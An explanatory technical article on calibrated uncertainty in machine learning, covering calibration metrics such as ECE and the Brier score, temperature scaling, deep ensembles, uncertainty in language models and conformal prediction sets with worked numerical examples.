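# Calibrated uncertainty: how machine learning systems can signal when they are likely to be wrong

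## What calibration means and how it is measured

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster gives its predictions match how often those predictions come true. A weather service is well calibrated if rain falls on about seven in ten of the days for which it gave a 70% chance. The same test applies to machine learning systems that label images, read scans or answer questions, since most of them can give each answer a number that people read as the chance that it is right. If people can trust that number, they can act on the confident answers and check the rest. Meteorologists worked out most of the basic measures between 1950 and the 1970s. Machine learning researchers took up the subject in large numbers after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that modern networks tend to be overconfident.

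At about the same time, a series of workshops called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild addressed the broader question of when a system that has performed well in the past can be trusted to keep doing so. The first was held in June 2016 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Its call for papers, *CfP: ICML Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* (Steinhardt, 2016), listed three themes: robustness, adaptation and monitoring. Recognizing a bad input and acting cautiously was only one question under robustness. By September, it had become a separate theme, called awareness, in *CfP: NIPS workshop on Reliable Machine Learning* (Steinhardt, 2016), the call for a second workshop at the NIPS conference in Barcelona.

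The September call listed four questions under awareness: whether a system can recognise and signal that its predictions are no longer reliable, whether it can identify strange inputs and respond conservatively, whether it can detect changes in its environment that require retraining, and whether it can detect that its model is misspecified (built on wrong assumptions about the data) or poorly calibrated. The 2017 ICML call repeated all four word for word. Jacob Steinhardt and Adrian Weller helped organise all three workshops, and Percy Liang, Tom Dietterich, Andrew Critch, Jessica Taylor, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, David Duvenaud and Smitha Milli each helped with one or two.

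Calibration appears by name only in the last question, but the first depends on it too, because a warning that an answer may be wrong is of little use if nobody knows how often such warnings are right.

### Confidence and the reliability diagram

Confidence, in what follows, is the probability a system gives that its answer is correct. A classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, computes a probability for every class, and its confidence is the largest of them. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by the condition

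P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a system is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be right. Calibration describes groups of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. It also depends on the inputs, so the same system can be calibrated on one set of data and not on another.

This is the most common definition and also the most lenient. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, also describes a stricter one, which requires the probabilities for all classes to be right together, and notes that the difference can matter for safety. For example, a system that reads scans might be well calibrated for its leading diagnosis but still give an inaccurate probability for a rare tumour that it ranks as less likely.

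For example, a system might make 100 predictions with confidence 0.9 and get 75 right, then make another 100 with confidence 0.6 and get 60 right. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, so the points for a perfectly calibrated system lie on the diagonal. The 0.6 group lies on the diagonal, but the 0.9 group lies 0.15 below it, so the system is overconfident in its higher-confidence predictions.

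Bad luck is very unlikely to explain this result. A system that really was right 90% of the time would average 90 correct answers in 100, with a standard deviation of 3, so 75 is five standard deviations short. With only ten answers in the group, the same gap of 15 percentage points would have been very weak evidence of miscalibration.

### Expected calibration error

Real systems spread their confidence over many values, so researchers first sort the predictions into bins, commonly ten or fifteen of equal width. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between accuracy and confidence across the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

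ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accₖ − confₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of predictions in bin k, N is the total number of predictions, accₖ is the fraction of predictions in the bin that are correct, and confₖ is their average confidence. With ten bins, the two groups in the example fall into separate bins, and the ECE is ½ · |0.75 − 0.9| + ½ · |0.60 − 0.6| = 0.075.

The ECE depends on where the bin boundaries are. Suppose 75 of the answers at 0.6 had been right instead of 60. With ten bins, the ECE would be 0.15, because the answers at 0.6 would be underconfident by 0.15 and the other group overconfident by 0.15. With two bins split at 0.5, all 200 answers would fall in the upper bin. Average confidence and accuracy there would both be 0.75, so the ECE would be zero.

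The number of bins can change the result of a published comparison. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, measured several confidence signals on the same 842 questions. With fifteen bins, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037 and looked clearly better calibrated than a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations), which had an ECE of 0.050. With ten bins, the two were about equal, at 0.033 and 0.034. More refined methods do not remove the difficulty altogether. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator can reliably recover the squared-gap version of ECE from a finite sample without assumptions about the data.

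Averages can also hide errors within a bin. Of the 100 answers at 0.6, 50 might be to easy questions, with 40 right, and 50 to hard ones, with 20 right. The bin would look perfectly calibrated, although 0.6 is too low for the easy questions and too high for the hard ones.

### The Brier score and honest probabilities

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was after something else: a way of marking weather forecasts that would not tempt the forecaster to put down anything but an honest opinion. In its usual modern form the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

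Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. (Brier's original version adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so its scores are twice as large.) In the example, each right answer at 0.9 scores 0.01 and each wrong one scores 0.81, so that group averages 0.21. The 0.6 group averages 0.24, and the whole set averages 0.225.

Squaring the error rewards a system for reporting the true probability. Suppose an answer has a true chance q of being right and the system reports p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The system's report doesn't affect the second term. The first is zero only when p = q, so overstating or understating the probability worsens the expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score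 than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test. One example uses the plain distance between p and y instead of the squared difference. If an answer has a 0.75 chance of being correct, reporting 0.75 gives an average penalty of 0.375, while reporting complete certainty gives only 0.25, so a forecaster does better by overstating confidence. Brier wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he reports unjustified zeros and ones under the squared score.

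ECE is not a proper score either. Of the 200 predictions, 135 (67.5%) are right. Suppose a second system gives the same answers but assigns confidence 0.675 to every one. Its ECE is zero, and its Brier score is 0.219, slightly better than the first system's 0.225. Yet its confidence scores don't help identify the 65 wrong answers. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) describe this trivial solution as a weakness of ECE in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*

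A third system keeps the two groups separate and corrects only the first system's inflated figure, from 0.9 to 0.75. Its ECE is also zero, and its Brier score is 0.214, the best of the three.

### Why calibration is not enough

The missing quality is discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whether or not the numbers are calibrated. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The constant system scores 0.5. The other two have the same score, 0.585, because changing 0.9 to 0.75 does not change the order of the answers.

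The Brier score takes in both qualities, and the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to pull them apart:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, interprets the three terms using only scores already calculated. Uncertainty is the constant system's score, 0.219375, and reflects how hard the questions are to predict when nothing distinguishes them. Resolution is the improvement from the constant system to the corrected one, 0.219375 − 0.21375 = 0.005625. Reliability is the amount that miscalibration adds to the original system's score, 0.225 − 0.21375 = 0.01125. The name is misleading, since a large reliability term means poor calibration.

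| Confidence given | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.01125 | 0.005625 | 0.219375 | 0.225 | 0.585 |
| 0.675 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.219375 | 0.219375 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.005625 | 0.219375 | 0.21375 | 0.585 |

The first system scores worse than the constant one because the penalty for its overconfidence is twice the gain from its modest ability to sort answers. Recalibration removes the whole penalty but cannot add resolution. The system has little resolution to begin with, so even the corrected version removes less than 3% of the original uncertainty.

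Ghosh and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, five open-weight ones from the Qwen2.5 family. Stated confidence did better on ECE, the usual measure, with 0.033 over ten bins against 0.068 for the agreement among ten sampled answers. But agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Once adjusted on held-out questions, stated confidence had mostly clustered near the overall rate of correct answers, much as the constant system does. The models are small and no longer recent, so the figures may not carry over to current ones, but the warning against ranking methods by ECE alone still applies.

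The practical test is abstention, which means declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, when confidence is too low. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that hands over to a doctor. Abstention needs calibration so that the confidence threshold matches the actual accuracy. Someone who wants answers at least 80% likely to be right would accept the first system's 0.9 group, although a quarter of it is wrong, while the corrected system would rightly offer nothing. Abstention also needs discrimination, so that dropping the less confident answers removes more of the errors. Someone content with 70% could keep the corrected system's better group and drop the other, which would reduce the error rate from 32.5% to 25% but lose 60 of the 135 right answers.

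The loss of correct answers stays high in more realistic conditions. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated language model that is wrong a quarter of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71, which they consider typical of factual question answering. Cutting its errors to 5% by abstention meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 and above. A system can therefore report its average error rate accurately and still be a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

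### Unfamiliar data and two kinds of uncertainty

All these figures describe only the data they were measured on. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or calibrated on and the data it meets in use. Ovadia and colleagues study two forms. In the milder form, the inputs change but the right answer is still on the system's list, as when a classifier of handwritten digits receives rotated digits. In the other, the right answer is not on the list, as when the classifier receives a letter and any digit it returns is wrong. The second and third awareness questions are about cases like these, and a low ECE on familiar data does not answer them. If accuracy in the corrected system's 0.75 group fell to 50% on new data while its confidence stayed the same, the ECE would rise from zero to 0.125, and nobody could tell without labels for the new data.

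The reason a system is unsure also matters. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili should give each answer a probability of 0.5 in both cases. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the outcome. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge, which a dictionary would fix. A single confidence figure does not distinguish the two, although the sensible response differs, since consulting an expert would help only with the word.

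The boundary is less firm than the example suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves note that two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly once a second is added, which removes uncertainty that seemed irreducible. Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. Suppose the data have ruled out every model but two, one that gives "yes" a probability of 1 and one that gives it a probability of 0. *Position* (2025) observes that epistemic uncertainty is then at its highest if it means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means the number of models not ruled out.

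Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, uncertainty that more data would remove, conflicts with the standard mathematical measure. In Young's construction, all the training cases come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. In a second region, a hidden bit determines every label. A single case from the second region would reveal the bit, so the uncertainty about it is a lack of knowledge, but collecting more data from the first region never reduces it. Even if a small fraction of the training cases comes from the second region, a sample of n cases barely reduces the uncertainty unless that fraction is at least about 1/n.

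## Correcting a network's confidence and averaging over several networks

Most classifiers learn by minimising a proper scoring rule, which should favour accurate probabilities. The usual rule is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right class. But training minimises this score only on the training data. A large network can learn to classify almost all of its training examples correctly, so a confidence close to 1 is accurate on those examples. On new examples the network makes more mistakes, and the same confidence is too high.

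### How training makes a network overconfident

A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.87. If that class is correct, the loss is 0.14. Doubling all three logits raises the probability to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.02, although the network still chooses the same class. Training therefore keeps pushing the logits apart even after the network classifies the example correctly. If a new example produces the same logits but belongs to the second class, doubling them raises the loss from 2.1 to 4.0.

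Guo and colleagues saw this happen in a 110-layer ResNet, a common type of image network. They trained it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, using stochastic depth, which skips random layers at each training step. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its negative log-likelihood on those images got worse. ECE also rose as they made networks deeper or wider, and when they weakened the penalty on large weights, though they did not claim to have shown that these changes caused the rise.

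### Temperature scaling

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With a temperature of T = 2, logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.87 to 0.67. A temperature below 1 would raise it. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network's answers and accuracy don't change. A search finds the temperature that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled examples held out from training, usually in a fraction of a second.

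Fitting this single number cut the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet, trained on CIFAR-100 without stochastic depth, from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method, replaces T with a full table of weights, about 10,000 of them for 100 classes. Fitting these to 5,000 held-out images raised the ECE to 25.5%.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that any linear transformation of the logits that never changes the predicted class gives the same probabilities as temperature scaling with some value of T. A more flexible correction must therefore be nonlinear or risk changing the predicted class for some inputs.

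They also restate the older result that raising the temperature always spreads a classifier's probabilities more evenly. This does not hold for language models, which apply the temperature separately to each token (a word or part of a word). In their two-token counterexample, one first token makes the second nearly a coin flip, while the other makes it almost certain. Within a certain range, raising the temperature makes the model choose the latter first token more often, so the output as a whole becomes more predictable.

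Even on familiar data, temperature scaling has limits. With two classes, it cannot change how answers rank by confidence, so it does not improve discrimination. With more classes, it can reorder some answers, but only as a side effect. Fitting the temperature also requires held-out data that includes some of the network's mistakes. Mattei and Loureiro point out that if the network gets every held-out example right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which would make the network completely certain of every answer. This can happen by luck when the held-out set is small, and one safeguard is to rule out temperatures below 1.

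In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that some of the newest and most accurate were well calibrated without correction. High accuracy therefore does not have to bring overconfidence. The well-calibrated models notably included Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which don't use the sliding filters (convolutions) found in ResNets. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated, but differences between families mattered more. For one family, increasing the pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images had no consistent effect on calibration.

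Minderer and colleagues also asked which model to choose when one is more accurate and another is better calibrated. They assigned a penalty to each wrong answer and a smaller one to each abstention. As long as the models abstained on no more than 70% of cases, the more accurate model had a lower overall penalty in every model family they studied.

### Averaging over possible networks

Temperature scaling adjusts the confidence of one network. Many other settings of the weights would fit the training data about as well, and they might give different answers to a new question. A Bayesian neural network takes all of them into account. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights w before any training, and uses Bayes' rule to update it on the training data D. The result is the posterior:

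p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

To predict the label y of a new input x, it averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighting each by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size, because the term p(D) is a sum over every possible setting of the weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, a network with 1,000 weights would have about 10³⁰¹ settings, and real networks have millions or billions of weights that vary continuously. Practical methods therefore approximate the posterior. Variational inference, for example, replaces it with a simpler distribution, often a separate bell curve for each weight.

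In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed an approximation that takes less computation. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Engineers normally turn dropout off when training ends. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gal and Ghahramani's method leaves it on, runs the same input through the network several times with different units switched off each time, and averages the results to make a prediction.

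This may not be truly Bayesian. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) object that a posterior has to depend on the training data, whereas the dropout rate is often fixed without reference to the data. They find it more plausible to see the thinned-out networks as an ensemble whose members share weights.

Averaging the predictions of several networks discards information about how much they disagree. Suppose four networks each give "yes" a probability of 0.5 on one question. On another, two give it 0.99 and two give it 0.01. The average is 0.5 both times, but on the second question the networks are confident and contradict each other.

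Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, use a formula that separates the two cases. If the uncertainty of a prediction is 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities, then

uncertainty of the average = disagreement + average uncertainty of the members

The left side is 0.5 for both questions. For the first, disagreement contributes 0 and average uncertainty contributes 0.5. For the second, disagreement contributes 0.48 and average uncertainty contributes 0.02.

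Many researchers treat the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty and the remainder as aleatoric. This makes sense for the second question, because more data could show which pair of networks is right. But networks can also agree when they still have more to learn. Four networks trained without any Swahili might all give 0.5 to each meaning of "kichwa". Their disagreement would be zero, although all their uncertainty would be epistemic.

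### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed training several networks, five by default, and taking the unweighted average of their probabilities. The networks have the same design and learn from the same data under a proper scoring rule, but each starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different random order. An optional step adds training examples altered slightly to increase the loss. Giving each network its own random sample of the data, as is common in other ensembles, made the results worse. Such a sample, drawn with replacement, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

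The benefit of averaging is easy to calculate for the Brier score. If "yes" is the right answer to the second question, the four networks have an average score of 0.49, while their average prediction of 0.5 scores 0.25. The difference, 0.24, equals the variance of the four probabilities. Abe and colleagues show that the difference always equals the variance, so an ensemble never scores worse than its members do on average, and it gains most where they disagree most.

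On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, going from one network to five reduced the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1% and the negative log-likelihood from 0.959 to 0.809. Using ten networks reduced them only slightly further, to 18.7% and 0.789.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then gave them letters. A good system should spread its probability widely across the digits. With dropout, the network still labelled some letters as digits with near certainty. The deep ensemble's predictions became much more uncertain as the researchers added networks. Its members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

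### When the data change

A letter among digits is an extreme case, and gradual changes are more common in practice. Ovadia and colleagues tested the main methods on images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which is similar to CIFAR-100 but has ten classes. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each, for 80 corruptions in all. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption grew stronger. The table shows the ECE for the median corruption and for the upper quartile, which the worst quarter of corruptions exceeded.

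| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well under mild corruption. At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, it had an ECE of 0.022, better than the ensemble's 0.031. It failed as the shift grew because its single temperature corrects only the overconfidence found on clean images. When corruption reduces accuracy faster than confidence, the network needs a higher temperature, and fitting one requires labels for the new images.

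The ensembles held up best overall, but not in every test. Ovadia and colleagues simulated a shift in data about clicks on advertisements by replacing some of the input values with random ones. Temperature scaling then made calibration worse, with a median ECE of 0.113 against 0.097 for the uncorrected network. The ensemble, at 0.100, was no better calibrated than the uncorrected network, and dropout did best at 0.085. Variational inference did best on rotated and displaced digits, although it had been the least accurate method on ordinary digits and was hard to get working on larger problems.

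Even the best method could be badly overconfident. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix that included sequences from 60 other classes. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of the answers they gave with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

### Would one larger network do as well?

An ensemble of five networks needs five times the computing and storage of one, which could instead be used for a single larger network. To test whether ensembles do better only because they are larger, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their CIFAR networks. This did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium to heavy corruption, so size alone did not seem to explain the ensembles' success.

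Abe and colleagues came to a different view by comparing an ensemble with a larger network that performed equally well. Their ensemble of four ResNets and a single wider network both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with errors summed over all classes. On a newly collected test set, where networks generally do worse, both scored about 0.210. They also improved on a single small ResNet on much the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the ordinary test set and 0.76 on the new one. Across a larger collection of networks, ensembles did about as well on shifted data as single networks with the same performance on familiar data.

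Abe and colleagues also found that disagreement among an ensemble's members added little evidence that an image was unfamiliar beyond what the members' own uncertainty already gave. The members did disagree more on shifted images, but the disagreement was nearly the same when the researchers compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain.

The two sets of results are compatible. Doubling a network's width may not make it match an ensemble, but a single network that does match an ensemble on familiar data seems to hold up equally well when the data change. Finding such a network can take considerable work, and Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve on a given model. Minderer and colleagues offer some support for looking for one. They found that on corrupted ImageNet images, the calibration of Vision Transformers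 and MLP-Mixers worsened more slowly than that of other families, and larger models generally held up better than smaller ones.

### Large language models

All these experiments used classifiers that are tiny by 2026 standards. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) still describes deep ensembles as the practical state of the art for large models, but with significant training and storage requirements. Those requirements usually make ensembles impractical for a language model with billions of weights.

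Much recent work therefore applies Bayesian methods only to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. A typical correction to a 4,096-by-4,096 table of weights has about 65,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million, which makes an approximate posterior practical to compute.

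Fine-tuning can bring back the problem that Guo and colleagues described. When Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a small set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, its accuracy rose from 51% to 76%, but its negative log-likelihood worsened from 1.66 to 2.61. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayesian-LoRA* that their Bayesian version of fine-tuning cut ECE by up to 84% in models with 7 to 30 billion weights, using about 1.2 times the usual training compute.

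Samplawski and colleagues give a reason for caution about such gains, because they found that fine-tuning barely improves accuracy on several of the standard tests. On one set of science questions, it raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. A Bayesian method can then do little except recalibrate the model on familiar data, and temperature scaling was often competitive at this with far less effort. The researchers propose harder tasks, such as predicting the output of a logic circuit, where fine-tuning raised accuracy from 39% to 84%.

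Full ensembles of language models are rare, but Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, assembled small ones from public models of similar size and from small models they trained themselves. They divide the loss that better knowledge could remove into two parts. Averaging removes the first part, which shows up as disagreement among the members. The second part remains because the members share the same errors, as with the four networks that have not learned Swahili.

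Both parts shrink as models grow, but the shared part shrinks faster. According to curves fitted to the public models, a tenfold increase in size reduces the disagreement by roughly 24% to 37% and the shared part by 42% to 53%. Disagreement should therefore reveal a growing share of what larger models do not know. The size of that share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text itself is.

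Ravanbakhsh and colleagues contrast this trend with Abe and colleagues' conclusion, since the curves imply that an ensemble will eventually beat a single larger model with the same budget. This is still mostly a forecast, because most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger model on ordinary text, although the gap generally narrowed with size. Some ensembles did better than the larger model on specialised material, including chess games and chemical formulas, where disagreement could be several times higher.

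Alternatives that take less compute than training fully independent models lose much of the disagreement between models. Two copies that shared the first half of their training and then continued separately lost about 63% of it, by the fitted curve's estimate. Pairs of LoRA corrections to a model just over 60% of the way through its training disagreed even less, only a quarter to a half as much as copies that had continued training all their weights from the same point. Such pairs share almost everything the original model learned, including its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

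## Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, guarantees how often a model will be wrong by giving a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Temperature scaling and ensembles can improve a model's probabilities, but they don't provide this guarantee. Coverage is the fraction of cases in which the prediction set contains the true answer. Someone who can accept a 10% error rate asks for 90% coverage, and the sets are larger where the model is less sure.

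### Building a prediction set

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and some labelled cases held out from training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the steps for a classifier:

1. Give each of the n held-out cases a score, equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. A high score means that the model did badly.
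2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the acceptable error rate.
3. For a new case, score every possible label in the same way and keep those that score no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into foxes, wolves and dogs, and nine held-out photographs have scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.90. For an error rate of 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.55. The set for a new photograph therefore contains every label with a probability of at least 0.45.

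If the classifier gives fox, wolf and dog probabilities of 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02, the set contains only "fox". If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04, it contains "fox" and "wolf". If they are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, no label reaches the threshold of 0.45, so the set is empty.

An empty set means that the model gave no label as much probability as it usually gives the true one, not that the photograph shows some other animal. An empty set never contains the true label, so it counts toward the 20% of sets that are allowed to be wrong. If a tenth of all sets were empty and overall coverage was 80%, the other sets would contain the true label about 89% of the time. An empty set is a good reason to pass the case to a person.

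Adaptive prediction sets avoid the problem by using a different score. The score for each held-out case is the sum of the probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one. If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04 and the second label is true, the score is 0.96. For a new case, the method adds labels to the set, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches the threshold. The set includes the label that reaches the threshold, so it always contains at least one label. With a threshold of 0.90, the three photographs would get sets of one, two and three labels.

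According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the simpler score gives the smallest sets on average, but they tend to cover hard cases too rarely and easy ones too often. Adaptive sets are meant to reduce this imbalance.

### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the held-out cases and the new case could be put in any order without changing their joint probability. Independent draws from the same source satisfy it. If it holds and no two scores are tied, then

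1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The lower bound holds even with ties. With nine held-out cases and a target error rate of 20%, coverage is between 80% and 90%. With 1,000 cases, coverage exceeds its target by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The proof of the lower bound uses the score of the new photograph's true label, as if that label were known. Because the new photograph and the nine held-out ones are exchangeable, this score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. The set contains the true label if its score is no higher than the eighth-lowest held-out score, which happens exactly when it ranks among the lowest eight of all ten. This has probability 8/10.

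In general, let k be (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The new score ranks among the lowest k of n + 1 with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Rounding up adds less than 1, which gives the upper bound of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The same argument is why step 2 uses n + 1. With nine cases and a 5% error rate, the position is 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There are only nine scores, so the set must include every label.

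The proof does not require the model to be accurate. A bad model gives high scores to the held-out cases as well, which raises the threshold until enough true labels pass. The sets become larger as a result. If the scores were random noise, each label would have about an 80% chance of passing, so a classifier with 1,000 classes would return about 800 of them. For numerical predictions, a common score is the size of the error, and the set is a range around the prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that a poor model can make such ranges infinitely wide.

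Better uncertainty estimates still help, because they make the sets more informative. The score can come from the spread of an ensemble's predictions, dropout, or a language model's stated confidence.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage with a particular small set can fall well below the target. With nine cases and a target of 80%, the threshold has about a 20% chance of giving long-run coverage below 70%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92% for a target of 90%.

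### Coverage is an average over cases

Coverage of 90% is an average over all inputs, so prediction sets can be right less often for some inputs than for others. If coverage is 95% on the easy four fifths of cases and 70% on the hard fifth, the average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a likely range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients and wrong for every patient under 25.

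Ideally, coverage would reach the target for each individual input. Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no method can usefully guarantee this without assumptions about the data. If inputs vary continuously, a method with this guarantee for every possible distribution must give ranges of infinite average length at almost every input. A finite sample is unlikely to contain anyone with exactly the same measurements as a new patient, so unless similar patients can be assumed to have similar outcomes, the data cannot rule out that the new patient is an exception.

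Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to demand 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. But the ranges would be very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better if it has to guarantee 95% coverage in every possible group that large.

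A partial remedy is to choose a few groups in advance and calibrate a separate threshold for each. In the earlier example, this would raise coverage on the hard cases from 70% to 90% by making their sets larger, while the easy cases would get smaller sets. Coverage is still an average within each group, and the method requires enough held-out cases from every group and a user who knows which group a new case belongs to.

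A variant works for groups defined by the true label. A hospital might want 95% coverage among patients who have cancer, although it does not yet know which patients those are. It can calibrate one threshold for each diagnosis and test each possible diagnosis against its own threshold.

### When new cases differ from old ones

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so it can undermine conformal prediction as it does temperature scaling. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a system calibrated on scans of equal numbers of infants and adults, and then used where only 5% of patients are infants. The threshold reflects the wrong mix of patients.

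If the new mix is known, reweighting the held-out cases can restore the guarantee, as Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Each case's weight is how common its input is in use divided by how common it was in calibration. An infant's scan would have a weight of 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 and an adult's 0.95/0.50 = 1.9. The threshold is then the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α of the total, which includes the new case's weight.

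They tested this on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of new cases from the same distribution but only 82.2% after the researchers shifted the inputs. Reweighting with the correct weights brought coverage back to 90.8%, and weights estimated from unlabelled inputs brought it to 91.0%.

The method works only if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, so it would not help if a disease began to look different on scans. It also needs weights that are known or well estimated, and estimating them is harder for images or text than for the five measurements that described each aerofoil.

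Uneven weights also make the calibration set less informative. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 scans weighted as above are only about as informative as 550 unweighted ones. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes reweighting as the standard tool for this kind of shift. It shows how a stricter target can make the guarantee hold with high probability for the particular calibration set used, instead of only on average.

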